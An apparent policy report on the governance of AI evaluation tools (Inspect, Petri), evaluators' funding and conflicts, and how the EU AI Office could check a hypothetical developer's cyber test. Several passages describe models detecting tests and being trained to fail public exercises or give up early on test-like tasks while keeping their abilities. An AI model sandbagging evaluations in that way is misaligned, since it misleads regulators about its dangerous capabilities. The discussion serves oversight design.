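Many evaluators rely on Inspect, so it matters who can change it. People usually call it a British government tool, and the package record for a September release, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), lists the institute as its author. The institute's guide to Inspect also credits Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

### From AISI to Meridian Labs

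In 2024 Allaire was a staff engineer at AISI and led the work on Inspect. Allaire explained in *Case Study* that AISI had made the software open to build trust and encourage other organisations to take part.

ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* shows that 155 accounts had proposed 1,613 changes to the code by late summer 2025. Allaire's two accounts proposed 655 of them (41%), and the next most active account proposed 345, so two people probably made 62% of the proposals. Excluding Allaire's, accounts with names that point to the British government proposed at least 126 (8%). Other government staff may use personal accounts, and Allaire did some of his work while at AISI, so these figures don't measure Meridian's share.

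AISI still formally controls the official code, which is in a government GitHub account named after a business and energy department that Britain abolished in 2023. Whoever runs that account decides who can approve changes, so AISI could stop Meridian from approving them, but it would then have to replace some of the people who know the code best.

Under the MIT licence, who owns the copyright matters less than who controls the official version. For example, if the maintainers changed the default from self-grading to one fixed grader, scores could shift for everyone who installed the update and hadn't chosen a grader.

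The related tools have moved further from the government:

| Tool | Who started it | Who develops it now | Who holds the official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI | AISI and Meridian Labs | British government |
| Inspect Evals | AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute | Generality Labs maintains the older tasks; authors maintain new ones | British government, for the older tasks |
| Inspect Scout | AISI and Meridian Labs | Meridian Labs | Meridian Labs |
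| Petri | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | Meridian Labs |

"Government-built" is therefore a fair description of how Inspect began, but it doesn't describe the whole set of tools well. The package record for Scout, Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, lists only Meridian as the author, although AISI helped build Scout and NIST says its American centre influenced some of the features.

It isn't clear who pays for Meridian's work. If AISI pays under a contract, as it did with Arcadia Impact for Inspect Evals, taxpayers still fund Inspect. If philanthropists pay, Inspect may depend on people who have invested in AI companies. A regulator that relies on Inspect should ask Meridian for a list of its funders. Other nonprofits in the field publish one. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic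 funder.

### Petri's new home

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri "independent of any AI lab", so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the move to donating to the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

While Anthropic ran Petri, it could have dropped a scenario from the official version because its next model did badly on it. The transfer solves this problem because Meridian would now have to agree to the removal.

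Meridian Labs inherited Petri's design from Anthropic, which chose the original scenarios, the faults that the judge model looks for, and the way the auditor model probes its target. The third version, from Meridian Labs, still includes built-in scenarios and a judge. Such choices can affect which company comes out ahead, even if nobody intended them to. Suppose a behaviour test has 100 scenarios, 80 about sabotage and 20 about flattery. Model A misbehaves in 10% of the sabotage scenarios and 40% of the flattery ones, while Model B misbehaves in 20% of each. Model A does better overall, misbehaving in 16% of scenarios to Model B's 20%. If the test were split evenly between sabotage and flattery, Model A's rate would rise to 25% and Model B would do better.

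| Mix of scenarios | Model A misbehaves in | Model B misbehaves in |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sabotage, 20 flattery | 16% | 20% |
| 50 sabotage, 50 flattery | 25% | 20% |

A developer that worries most about sabotage would probably weight the first version of its test toward sabotage and train its models to avoid it. Its model would then look safer than a rival's, even after the developer gave the test away. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had longer than most companies to find and fix the faults that Petri measures. Those improvements may be real, but a regulator can learn little from them about faults that Petri doesn't measure.

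Models often detect that they are being tested, so a newer add-on called Dish can run Petri with the instructions and surrounding software that a company uses in its real product. This creates a different kind of dependence, because outsiders can probably use Dish fully only if the company shares both.

A regulator can avoid much of this by keeping Petri's software and replacing the scenarios and the judge. A small team could write its own scenarios, since this takes no programming. Meridian could also publish who wrote each built-in scenario and ask people outside the companies to write more.

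### Five things to check

A change of owner may make a tool more independent in one respect but not in another. Five parts of independence can be checked separately: money, staff, authorship of the tests, choice of what to test, and freedom to publish. Choosing what to test includes deciding which systems to test, when to test them and which risks to look for, as the AI Security Institute noted in its early thinking on outside evaluations.

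| What to check | AISI | Meridian Labs | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cut off the money? | Ministers and Parliament | Unclear | Customers and investors |
| Where do the staff come from? | Several senior recruits had led teams at developers | The founder came from AISI | They work for the company whose models they test |
| Who wrote the tests? | AISI wrote some and borrowed others, including from developers | Anthropic wrote Petri's original scenarios | Anthropic wrote many of its own |
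| Who chooses what to test? | AISI, within ministers' priorities and the access that developers give | Whoever runs the tools, though Meridian sets the defaults | Anthropic, within its legal duties |
| Who can stop publication? | Ministers could; developers can refuse access next time | Users decide whether to publish their results | Anthropic decides what goes in its own reports |

Adding up the good answers into a score would be a mistake, because an evaluator can have funding free of conflicts of interest, no former company staff and its own tests, and still be of little use to the public if someone else can keep its results secret.

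Control over timing is easy to overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful. Alder could give an evaluator complete freedom in every other respect but invite them only a week before launch, when a bad result would be expensive to act on.

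### The evaluators' donors

Nonprofit evaluators face the hardest questions about funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up or support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

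Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a group called "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce got nothing directly from the companies, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. The percentages cover only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still held shares.

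Other evaluators depend on large gifts too. METR was due to receive about $17 million through one philanthropic programme, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

It is hard to predict whether Transluce would favor OpenAI or Anthropic, if either. It now works inside OpenAI, while Anthropic staff gave it about five times as much money as OpenAI staff did. A harsh report on Anthropic might upset more of Transluce's donors than a harsh report on OpenAI would. But employees who donate to an evaluator may want it to be strict with their employer.

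Bak-Coleman identifies no case of an evaluator changing a finding to please a donor, and says the point is about structure and public trust more than anyone's intentions. The essay is therefore weak evidence that existing results are wrong, but a stronger objection to using a donor-funded evaluator's tests as a public standard, because companies that fail the tests also have to accept the results. If Transluce's test led a regulator to delay an OpenAI model, OpenAI could point out that Anthropic's employees had helped fund Transluce.

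Some critics who are much more worried about AI also have doubts about these organisations. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues from a wish to prevent human extinction, and complains that groups such as Apollo Research, METR and AISI consistently avoid mentioning that risk. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions of that kind as "crank claims". No choice of risks will satisfy both, so an evaluator should at least publish its reasons for choosing the ones it tests.

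### Rules on conflicts of interest

Evaluators mainly reply that they have rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts alongside its results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. SecureBio also writes biological tests for the EU and the United States, so the standard already covers some government contractors.

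*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that evaluation reports should include context as well as results, because who ran the evaluation and under what conditions can affect the outcome as much as the method does.

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for judging evaluators, much as developers help define the best practice that regulators hold them to. Someone other than evaluators should check the rules, though who wrote them isn't a reason to reject them.

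Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, did so and found several gaps:

- **Past and future jobs:** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR could answer no even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
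- **Rival companies:** AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test, but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could carry on. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- **Future access:** An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.

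The forum could fix the first two by adding a few lines. The METR case is also less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR itself, which disclosed the conflict to its readers although the checklist had missed it.

Transluce's own policy goes further than disclosure. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating that developer's models. It also prohibits funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. However, Transluce enforces these rules itself.

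The third gap is the hardest to close, and AISI has the same weakness. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the forum's open letter, asking companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions and calling for funding that would continue after a bad report. Charles Teague, Meridian's chief executive, signed in a personal capacity. But a company can always give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back. The EU could do more than a letter, because its AI Office decides which evaluators it accepts as independent. The European Commission has already published a report on its workshop on the subject, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

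### Taking the code elsewhere

Open code offers some protection even if every conflict-of-interest rule fails. If Meridian changed Petri in a way that favoured one company, anyone could compare the new version with the old one line by line, and could keep developing the old one without permission from Meridian or Anthropic.

Inspect had 550 forks (copies that programmers make on GitHub) by June 2026, up from 286 the previous summer, according to Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*. Most programmers probably made them to suggest a change or try something out, so the count is weak evidence of who could run a rival version.

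Maintaining a separate copy of Inspect would take a lot of work. In the year to late summer 2025, contributors proposed 1,403 changes to Inspect, or about 27 a week, and the maintainers typically dealt with each in less than a day. A government that copied the code after a dispute would have the software immediately but might need months to build a team that understood it. AISI could guard against this delay by keeping at least two engineers on its own staff who regularly review and release new versions.

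The right to copy also does nothing for private tests, since outsiders have no code or questions to compare.

### Public money and its pressures

Public funding would free evaluators from relying on donors who own shares in AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model. The TÜVs grew out of associations that factory owners formed in the nineteenth century to inspect their steam boilers, so industry funding doesn't always compromise inspectors.

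It matters more whether a company can stop paying an evaluator after a bad result. If Alder hires an evaluator for £2 million and dislikes the report, it can hire someone else next year. If every large developer has to pay £2 million into a common fund and a public body assigns the evaluators, Alder pays the same whatever the evaluators find.

Developers have already pooled money for independent research, but no outside body manages it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped finance the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the forum, which is the developers' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since the original administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced its closure in June 2025. (The Meridian Institute is a different organisation from Meridian Labs.) The forum therefore manages money for research that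 may criticise its members.

Public funding gives a say over the tools to ministers, who have goals besides evaluating models. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models AISI tests, are also due to supply the model credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

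The institutes' stated purpose has also shifted. Since dropping "safety" from its name, their international network has presented its work as a way "to build trust and support confident adoption" of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute describes outside evaluators as crucial to "promoting trusted adoption". A strict test can serve that goal, because customers have little reason to trust a test that every product passes. But an official whose job is to promote adoption may find it awkward to publish a result that discourages it.

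There is no good evidence that ministers have changed one of AISI's results, and the institute has kept publishing findings that embarrass companies, including those from its cheating study. Political influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects. It is also easier to see in the United States, where the commerce secretary used an evaluation of DeepSeek to celebrate American AI. Private evaluators face political pressure too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism.

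Pressure on AISI could delay a result even if nobody asked the institute to hide it. Suppose Alder plans to announce a £1 billion data centre in the north of England, and a week earlier AISI finds that its model succeeds in 25 of the 40 break-ins. A minister might only ask the institute to check the result again. That would be a sensible precaution, but if the check took three weeks, the public would learn the result after the announcement and perhaps after the model's release.

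Britain has dealt with a similar problem in economic forecasting. The Treasury funds the Office for Budget Responsibility, but the law requires the office to publish its forecasts and gives it complete discretion over how it makes them. AISI has no such legal protection and is now part of the prime minister's office. Parliament could require it to publish the result of every completed pre-release test by a fixed date, with any dangerous details removed. Even then, ministers could cut AISI's budget, and Alder could withhold its next model.

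## Judging a developer's evaluation against the public standard

AISI's tools have no legal force in Britain, and a more independent AISI wouldn't change that. They could have some in the EU, because several rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* only work if somebody compares a developer's tests with what other people can do. The Code doesn't name Inspect or any other framework, but a public tool is the easiest point of comparison.

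### Openings in the EU code

Appendix 3.1 requires a developer's evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate under the test conditions, and external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by having outsiders repeat the test or by securely sharing the data and code with the AI Office. Under the glossary, using publicly available tools and technical standards also counts as evidence.

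Alder could therefore cite its use of Inspect, but this would only help others reproduce the score, since a rerun with the same step limit would give the same misleading result.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, gives public tools more weight. It requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to keep a model from performing below its ability, whether because the set-up is poor or because the model is holding back. Their elicitation must also match what the relevant criminals could achieve and the tools the model will have in normal use.

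Criminals can download Inspect too. If a model succeeds 25 times with Inspect's free agent and published settings but only 6 times in the developer's own test, the developer hasn't matched what criminals could get the model to do. The AI Office could conclude this without deciding whether Inspect is state of the art.

The Office would still have to decide how much time and money to assume the criminals have. For a separate rule about protecting models from theft, the code defines a typical outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If the Office used that definition, a 30-step limit would be very hard to defend. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack in AISI's December tests cost about $50 in computing, so €1 million would pay for around 20,000 such attacks.

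Appendix 2.2 offers a third opening, because it defines the "similarly safe or safer" models that can skip outside testing. A developer compares its new model with a reference model that has already been through the process or was on sale before the code came out. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no design difference that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. These benchmarks must be state of the art, which should rule out tests that nearly every model passes.

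The code lets the developer choose the number of benchmarks and the size of the margin, and both strongly affect the result. The table shows how often a new model would pass if it were only as capable as the model it is compared with and the errors on different benchmarks were independent. The standard error is for the difference between the two models' scores.

| Allowed margin | 2 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks |
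|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% |
| One standard error | 71% | 18% |
| Two standard errors | 96% | 79% |

A developer that runs fewer benchmarks is more likely to pass, even when its new model is more dangerous. If the new model is really one standard error better on every benchmark and the margin is one standard error, it passes 25% of the time with two benchmarks and 0.1% of the time with ten. The AI Office could remove the incentive to run fewer by publishing a list of required benchmarks, each with an exact version and a margin. Inspect Evals would be an obvious source for the list.

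The remaining openings are weaker. In recital (e), companies that sign the code recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but they don't promise to share anything. Measure 2.1, which uses the old name of the institutes' international network, requires developers to consider the network's published information when they list a model's risks, but only if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose. The measure covers which risks to look for, so it wouldn't require anyone to use the institutes' tests.

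### Which documents bind anyone

A tool can also gain weight through documents outside the code, and most of them bind nobody.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | Companies that sign commit to it; others must show compliance another way |
| AI Office guidance on the AI Act | The AI Office | Not law, but signatories have to read the code in line with it |
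| Harmonised European standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following it complies |
| Institutes' best practice document | The international network | None |
| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations | CAISI, within NIST | None |
| AISI's October 2026 paper on best practice | AISI | None |

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say it is meant to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards. A public tool would carry the most legal weight if it were part of a harmonised standard. If that standard required developers to raise the step limit until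 scores level off, those that did so could rely on the legal presumption of conformity, while others would have to explain why their own method was good enough.

Formal standards, however, are slow to change. Oxford AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says they offer well-developed terms and practices from fields such as aviation and medical devices, but notes that standards for AI risk predate general-purpose models and change less often than developers' own safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is no stable scientific consensus for a standard to record. A token limit can become outdated within a year, as the institutes' limit of 2.5 million did, so a standard should contain the rule for finding the limit, and the current number should go in a document that is easier to change.

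AI Office guidance is probably the best place for the number, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the code in line with any such guidance. The Office could publish a short list of tools, tasks and token limits, and revise it twice a year. A company could still challenge the list, and the EU's courts would make the final decision on what the Act means.

International standards could also count, because recital (d) lets signatories rely on them where they cover the same ground. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were well placed to help write such standards because they have technical staff and are part of government. It compared three possible groups of participating countries: those that had signed an AI declaration at a summit in Seoul, a group including the United States and China, and a globally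 inclusive group. The current network of institutes has no Chinese member, so a standard based on its work might have little influence on DeepSeek or Z.ai outside the European market.

### The institutes' best practice document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document, which covers tests that software scores automatically. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, which would include the AI Office's contractors.

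Much of the advice would help a regulator check somebody else's test:

- Give every version of a test a number, and record the exact code, model, provider and settings behind each result.
- Keep full logs, both of the model taking the test and of any model that grades it.
- Score all models by the same rules, but adapt the instructions to each model when the aim is to find its full ability.
- Check a sample of an AI grader's marks against human judgement.
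- State whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

The institutes name Inspect and Moonshot as examples of software that makes mistakes less likely and results easier to reproduce.

They also advise evaluators to divide the problems into separate sets, so that nobody tunes the set-up on the problems that produce the final score. As a starting point, they suggest two to five problems for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but with Alder's 40 break-ins it could leave only eight for the final score. If the model succeeded in five of those, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 31% to 86%. The institutes acknowledge that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of problems usually matters more. For expensive agent tests, it would make more sense to tune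 on old or public tasks and save the whole private set for the final run.

The document doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves agent tests to other publications, although many of its practices apply to them. Alder built its own agent test, and the AI Office's main problem would be interpreting the result. Alder could cite the document in its defence, because controlling costs is one of the document's three principles for designing a test, along with comparability and external validity. The institutes leave open whether a version that uses less computing counts as good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of work.

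The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft American guidance on benchmark evaluations, which goes into more detail on agents. NIST doesn't regulate AI developers, so nobody has to follow the guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is also voluntary, and offers ten practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.

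In September 2026, Britain's prime minister promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. In its paper the following month, AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

AISI's voluntary practices could affect what the EU code requires, because the code bases the state of the art on what providers accept. If enough developers accept a practice that AISI proposes, they raise the level that every signatory has to exceed. Developers can also keep that level low by not accepting the practice.

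British law doesn't yet offer anything similar. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in how the country deals with AI risks, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee, a group of MPs, can recommend a law but can't pass one.

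### Alder's report reaches the AI Office

Suppose Alder has signed the code and the AI Office receives its safety report. Alder's model succeeded in 6 of the 40 break-ins, and Alder would have stopped calling the risk low at 20. The model also solved 30 of the 50 public hacking exercises that Alder ran from Inspect Evals. The Office's results below are invented too.

Before it tests anything, the Office writes down that Alder will have to redo its risk assessment if the model succeeds in 20 or more break-ins under conditions that a well-funded criminal group could match. In an article that AISI summarises, France's institute recommends that evaluators know beforehand what decision a test informs and which results would change the next step.

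Measure 7.3 requires Alder to describe its tasks, scoring and elicitation, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office checks that Alder tested the version of the model it plans to sell, and records which versions of Inspect and the tasks Alder used. It then reads the five transcripts. In three of them, the model was still making progress when it reached step 30.

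If 22 of the 40 attempts ran out of steps, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 99% of the time. But if the model cheated in only two of the 40, a sample of five will miss both 76% of the time. The code lets the Office ask for more samples, so the Office requests all 40 transcripts. In them, the model succeeds 6 times, runs out of steps 22 times, and gives up or submits a wrong answer 12 times.

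To rerun the open tasks, the Office now needs the model itself, with its safeguards off, and a secure place to run the tests, with controls like those AISI added after its July incident. If Alder refuses to provide the model, the Office has a reason to use its power under Article 92 to evaluate it, because the transcripts suggest that Alder's information is insufficient.

The Office first repeats the 50 public exercises with Alder's settings and gets 29 successes to Alder's 30. It then repeats the break-ins and gets 6, the same as Alder. These results suggest that Alder reported its scores honestly and that the Office has installed the right model correctly. If the Office had got only 15 on the public exercises, it should have suspected its own set-up first, because it might, for instance, have left a filter on or received a compressed version of the model.

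**Comparing computing budgets.** The Office changes the step limit and the tools separately, so that it can tell which one matters.

| Hacking tools | 30 steps | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| Better public tools | 9 | 22 | 25 |

Raising the step limit alone adds 9 successes and better tools alone add 3, but together they add 19. An evaluator who tried only the better tools would have concluded that Alder's set-up was nearly adequate.

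Even 25 successes out of 40 is probably too low. The success rate with better tools rose from 55% to 62.5% between 150 and 300 steps. If tokens grow in line with steps, that is about 25 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whereas in AISI's study a score counts as level only if it rises by less than one point. With 40 break-ins and one attempt at each, a single extra success adds 2.5 points, so the Office could call the score level only if doubling the limit added no successes. It would need more tasks or more attempts at each to apply the rule properly.

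Alder's engineers wrote the 40 break-ins, which may be unusually easy or unusually well suited to their model. The Office therefore runs 20 unpublished break-ins from its contractors, with the better tools and 300 steps, and the model succeeds in 11. The Office also runs two older models on both sets to check that one set isn't much harder than the other, and they do about equally well on both.

The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 47% to 76% on Alder's break-ins and 34% to 74% on the private ones. Both intervals are well above Alder's figure of 15%, so the Office can be confident that this figure was far too low. But both include Alder's threshold of 20 in 40, or 50%, so the Office can be less confident that the model would succeed more than half the time on other networks of this kind.

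That is enough for the Office to make the decision it wrote down in advance. Under the code, developers must show that a risk is acceptable with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. Alder's margin was the gap between 6 and 20, and most or all of it came from the step limit. The Office therefore tells Alder to repeat the assessment with higher limits and revise its report.

The Office got the same results as Alder with the same settings, so the gap doesn't show that Alder cheated. It also doesn't show that customers could carry out these attacks, because the Office had turned the safeguards off. Alder could reply that its filters would stop nearly all of the attacks, and the Office would then have to test the filters. Alder could also object that no criminal would have tools as good as the Office's, but the Office can easily answer that it used only public tools. That is a good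 reason for a regulator to prefer public tools in this part of the test.

The Commission needs stronger evidence to take stronger action. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A success rate on simulated networks wouldn't establish such a concern by itself. The Office would also have to show that the networks resemble real ones and that criminals could get past the filters.

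The finding would also affect Alder's other models. If Alder had used this model as the safe reference for a later one, and this model lost that status, Alder would have six months to find another reference or put the later model through the full process.

### Do public institutes help set the state of the art?

The AI Office could reach its decision about Alder by showing that the company had fallen short of what criminals could do. Supporters of public tools often want to claim more, namely that the institutes help determine the state of the art itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

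1. The code places the state of the art at the forefront of research, governance and technology.
2. Public tools such as Inspect are widely used and belong to that forefront.
3. Whoever builds part of the forefront helps determine what the state of the art is.
4. Public institutes therefore help set the standard that developers have to meet.

The first premise comes from the code's definition. The second combines two claims that are in tension, that Inspect is accepted practice and that it is at the forefront. Its use by METR, CAISI and several developers is good evidence that it is accepted practice. But the code places the state of the art beyond best practice, and the more widely developers use a tool, the harder it is to argue that it is at the forefront.

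Some of the institutes' newer work is more plausibly at the forefront of evaluation. AISI's finding that scores on cyber tasks keep rising at 50 million tokens was ahead of most evaluators' practice when it came out. Inspect's basic loop of sending a question and scoring the answer is now common. The institutes therefore advance evaluation mainly through research on how to test, and their software helps other evaluators adopt the new methods until they become normal practice.

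The third premise also needs qualifying, because building a method at the forefront of the field doesn't give anyone the authority to declare it the standard. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues proposed that the AI Office should judge which methods qualify. If it does, the Office sets the standard, and the institutes supply candidate methods and evidence.

#### A minimum can still be useful

Critics can accept all this and still conclude that a common tool sets only a minimum, and they are mostly right about Inspect. A developer that runs its tests on Inspect with default settings has shown very little about whether it is at the forefront.

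Public tools set only a minimum standard, but that is enough to show that a developer has failed. A method that finds less than a free public tool does can hardly be beyond best practice. A regulator can therefore use public tools to reject an evaluation, as in Alder's case, but it shouldn't approve one just because its results match theirs.

The minimum also has to rise over time. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for American federal law, would have a regulator set standards that never fall below a level already set. If this rule applied to a particular test, it could force developers to keep running the test after it became obsolete, as Cybench may soon be for the best models. The rule would work better if it applied to how much a test finds. A developer could then replace the public method with its own, if that method found at least as much dangerous ability,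 or at least as many harmful answers, on the same models.

Such a rule would also help with recital (f), which credits developers for reaching equal safety by more efficient means, because the public method would be the standard for judging whether safety is equal. If Alder had a test that cost a tenth as much and still found 25 successes, Alder would deserve the credit.

#### Developers know more and have more computing power

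No institute can match a large developer's computing power, which limits what a public test can show. This limit matters much less when the institute is trying to prove a developer wrong. Alder claimed that its model could rarely break in, and the AI Office refuted this using a few hundred steps per attempt. To confirm that a model can't do something, though, an institute would have to search about as hard as a determined attacker, and for the best models that may soon cost more than it can afford.

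The code shifts part of this cost to developers. Appendix 3.4 requires them to give evaluation teams enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to the external evaluators they appoint. The AI Office could insist that "enough" means enough for the score to level off.

Developers' inside knowledge is harder to replace. They know how they trained a model, which prompts get the best results from it and what their staff use it for. They publish some of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging industry practices for testing dangerous abilities, and an institute can copy the good ones. But the forum's members choose what the report includes, and the forum calls it a snapshot of current practice.

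Evaluators who work inside the companies can learn more than those outside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who co-wrote it, also helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. Their proposal covers how companies monitor, restrict and align the models they use internally, which an institute can't test from outside. It addresses those risks well, but it makes the public standard depend partly on what private evaluators are free to publish. A regulator should ask these evaluators to report the prompts, tools and limits that worked best, so it can add them to its own tests.

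#### Developers can train for a fixed test

If the AI Office always runs the same 50 public exercises to test for dangerous abilities, developers will learn how to get low scores on them. Alder could train its model to refuse or fail those exercises while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

Private tasks are the usual remedy, and the code protects them to some extent. Developers that sign it promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without permission. For tests after release, they also promise not to train on this data without express permission. The AI Office should get the same terms in writing for its own tests, since these promises cover independent evaluators and don't mention the Office.

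With a small private set, the Office can detect only crude tuning. If Alder's model succeeded in 20% of the public exercises and 60% of 20 private ones, the Office would have good reason to suspect that Alder had tuned the model to the public exercises. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 60%, the Office would need nearly 400 public tasks and as many private ones. No public institute is likely to have 400 unpublished break-in tasks that each take an agent hours to attempt.

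The Office can make up for some of this by keeping the procedure fixed and changing the questions. A developer can memorise 50 exercises, but a rule to keep raising the token limit until the score levels off gives it no answers to memorise. The developer could still train its model to give up early on anything that looks like a test. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full ability, so the Office could ask for a version it can fine-tune and check whether a low score rises sharply.
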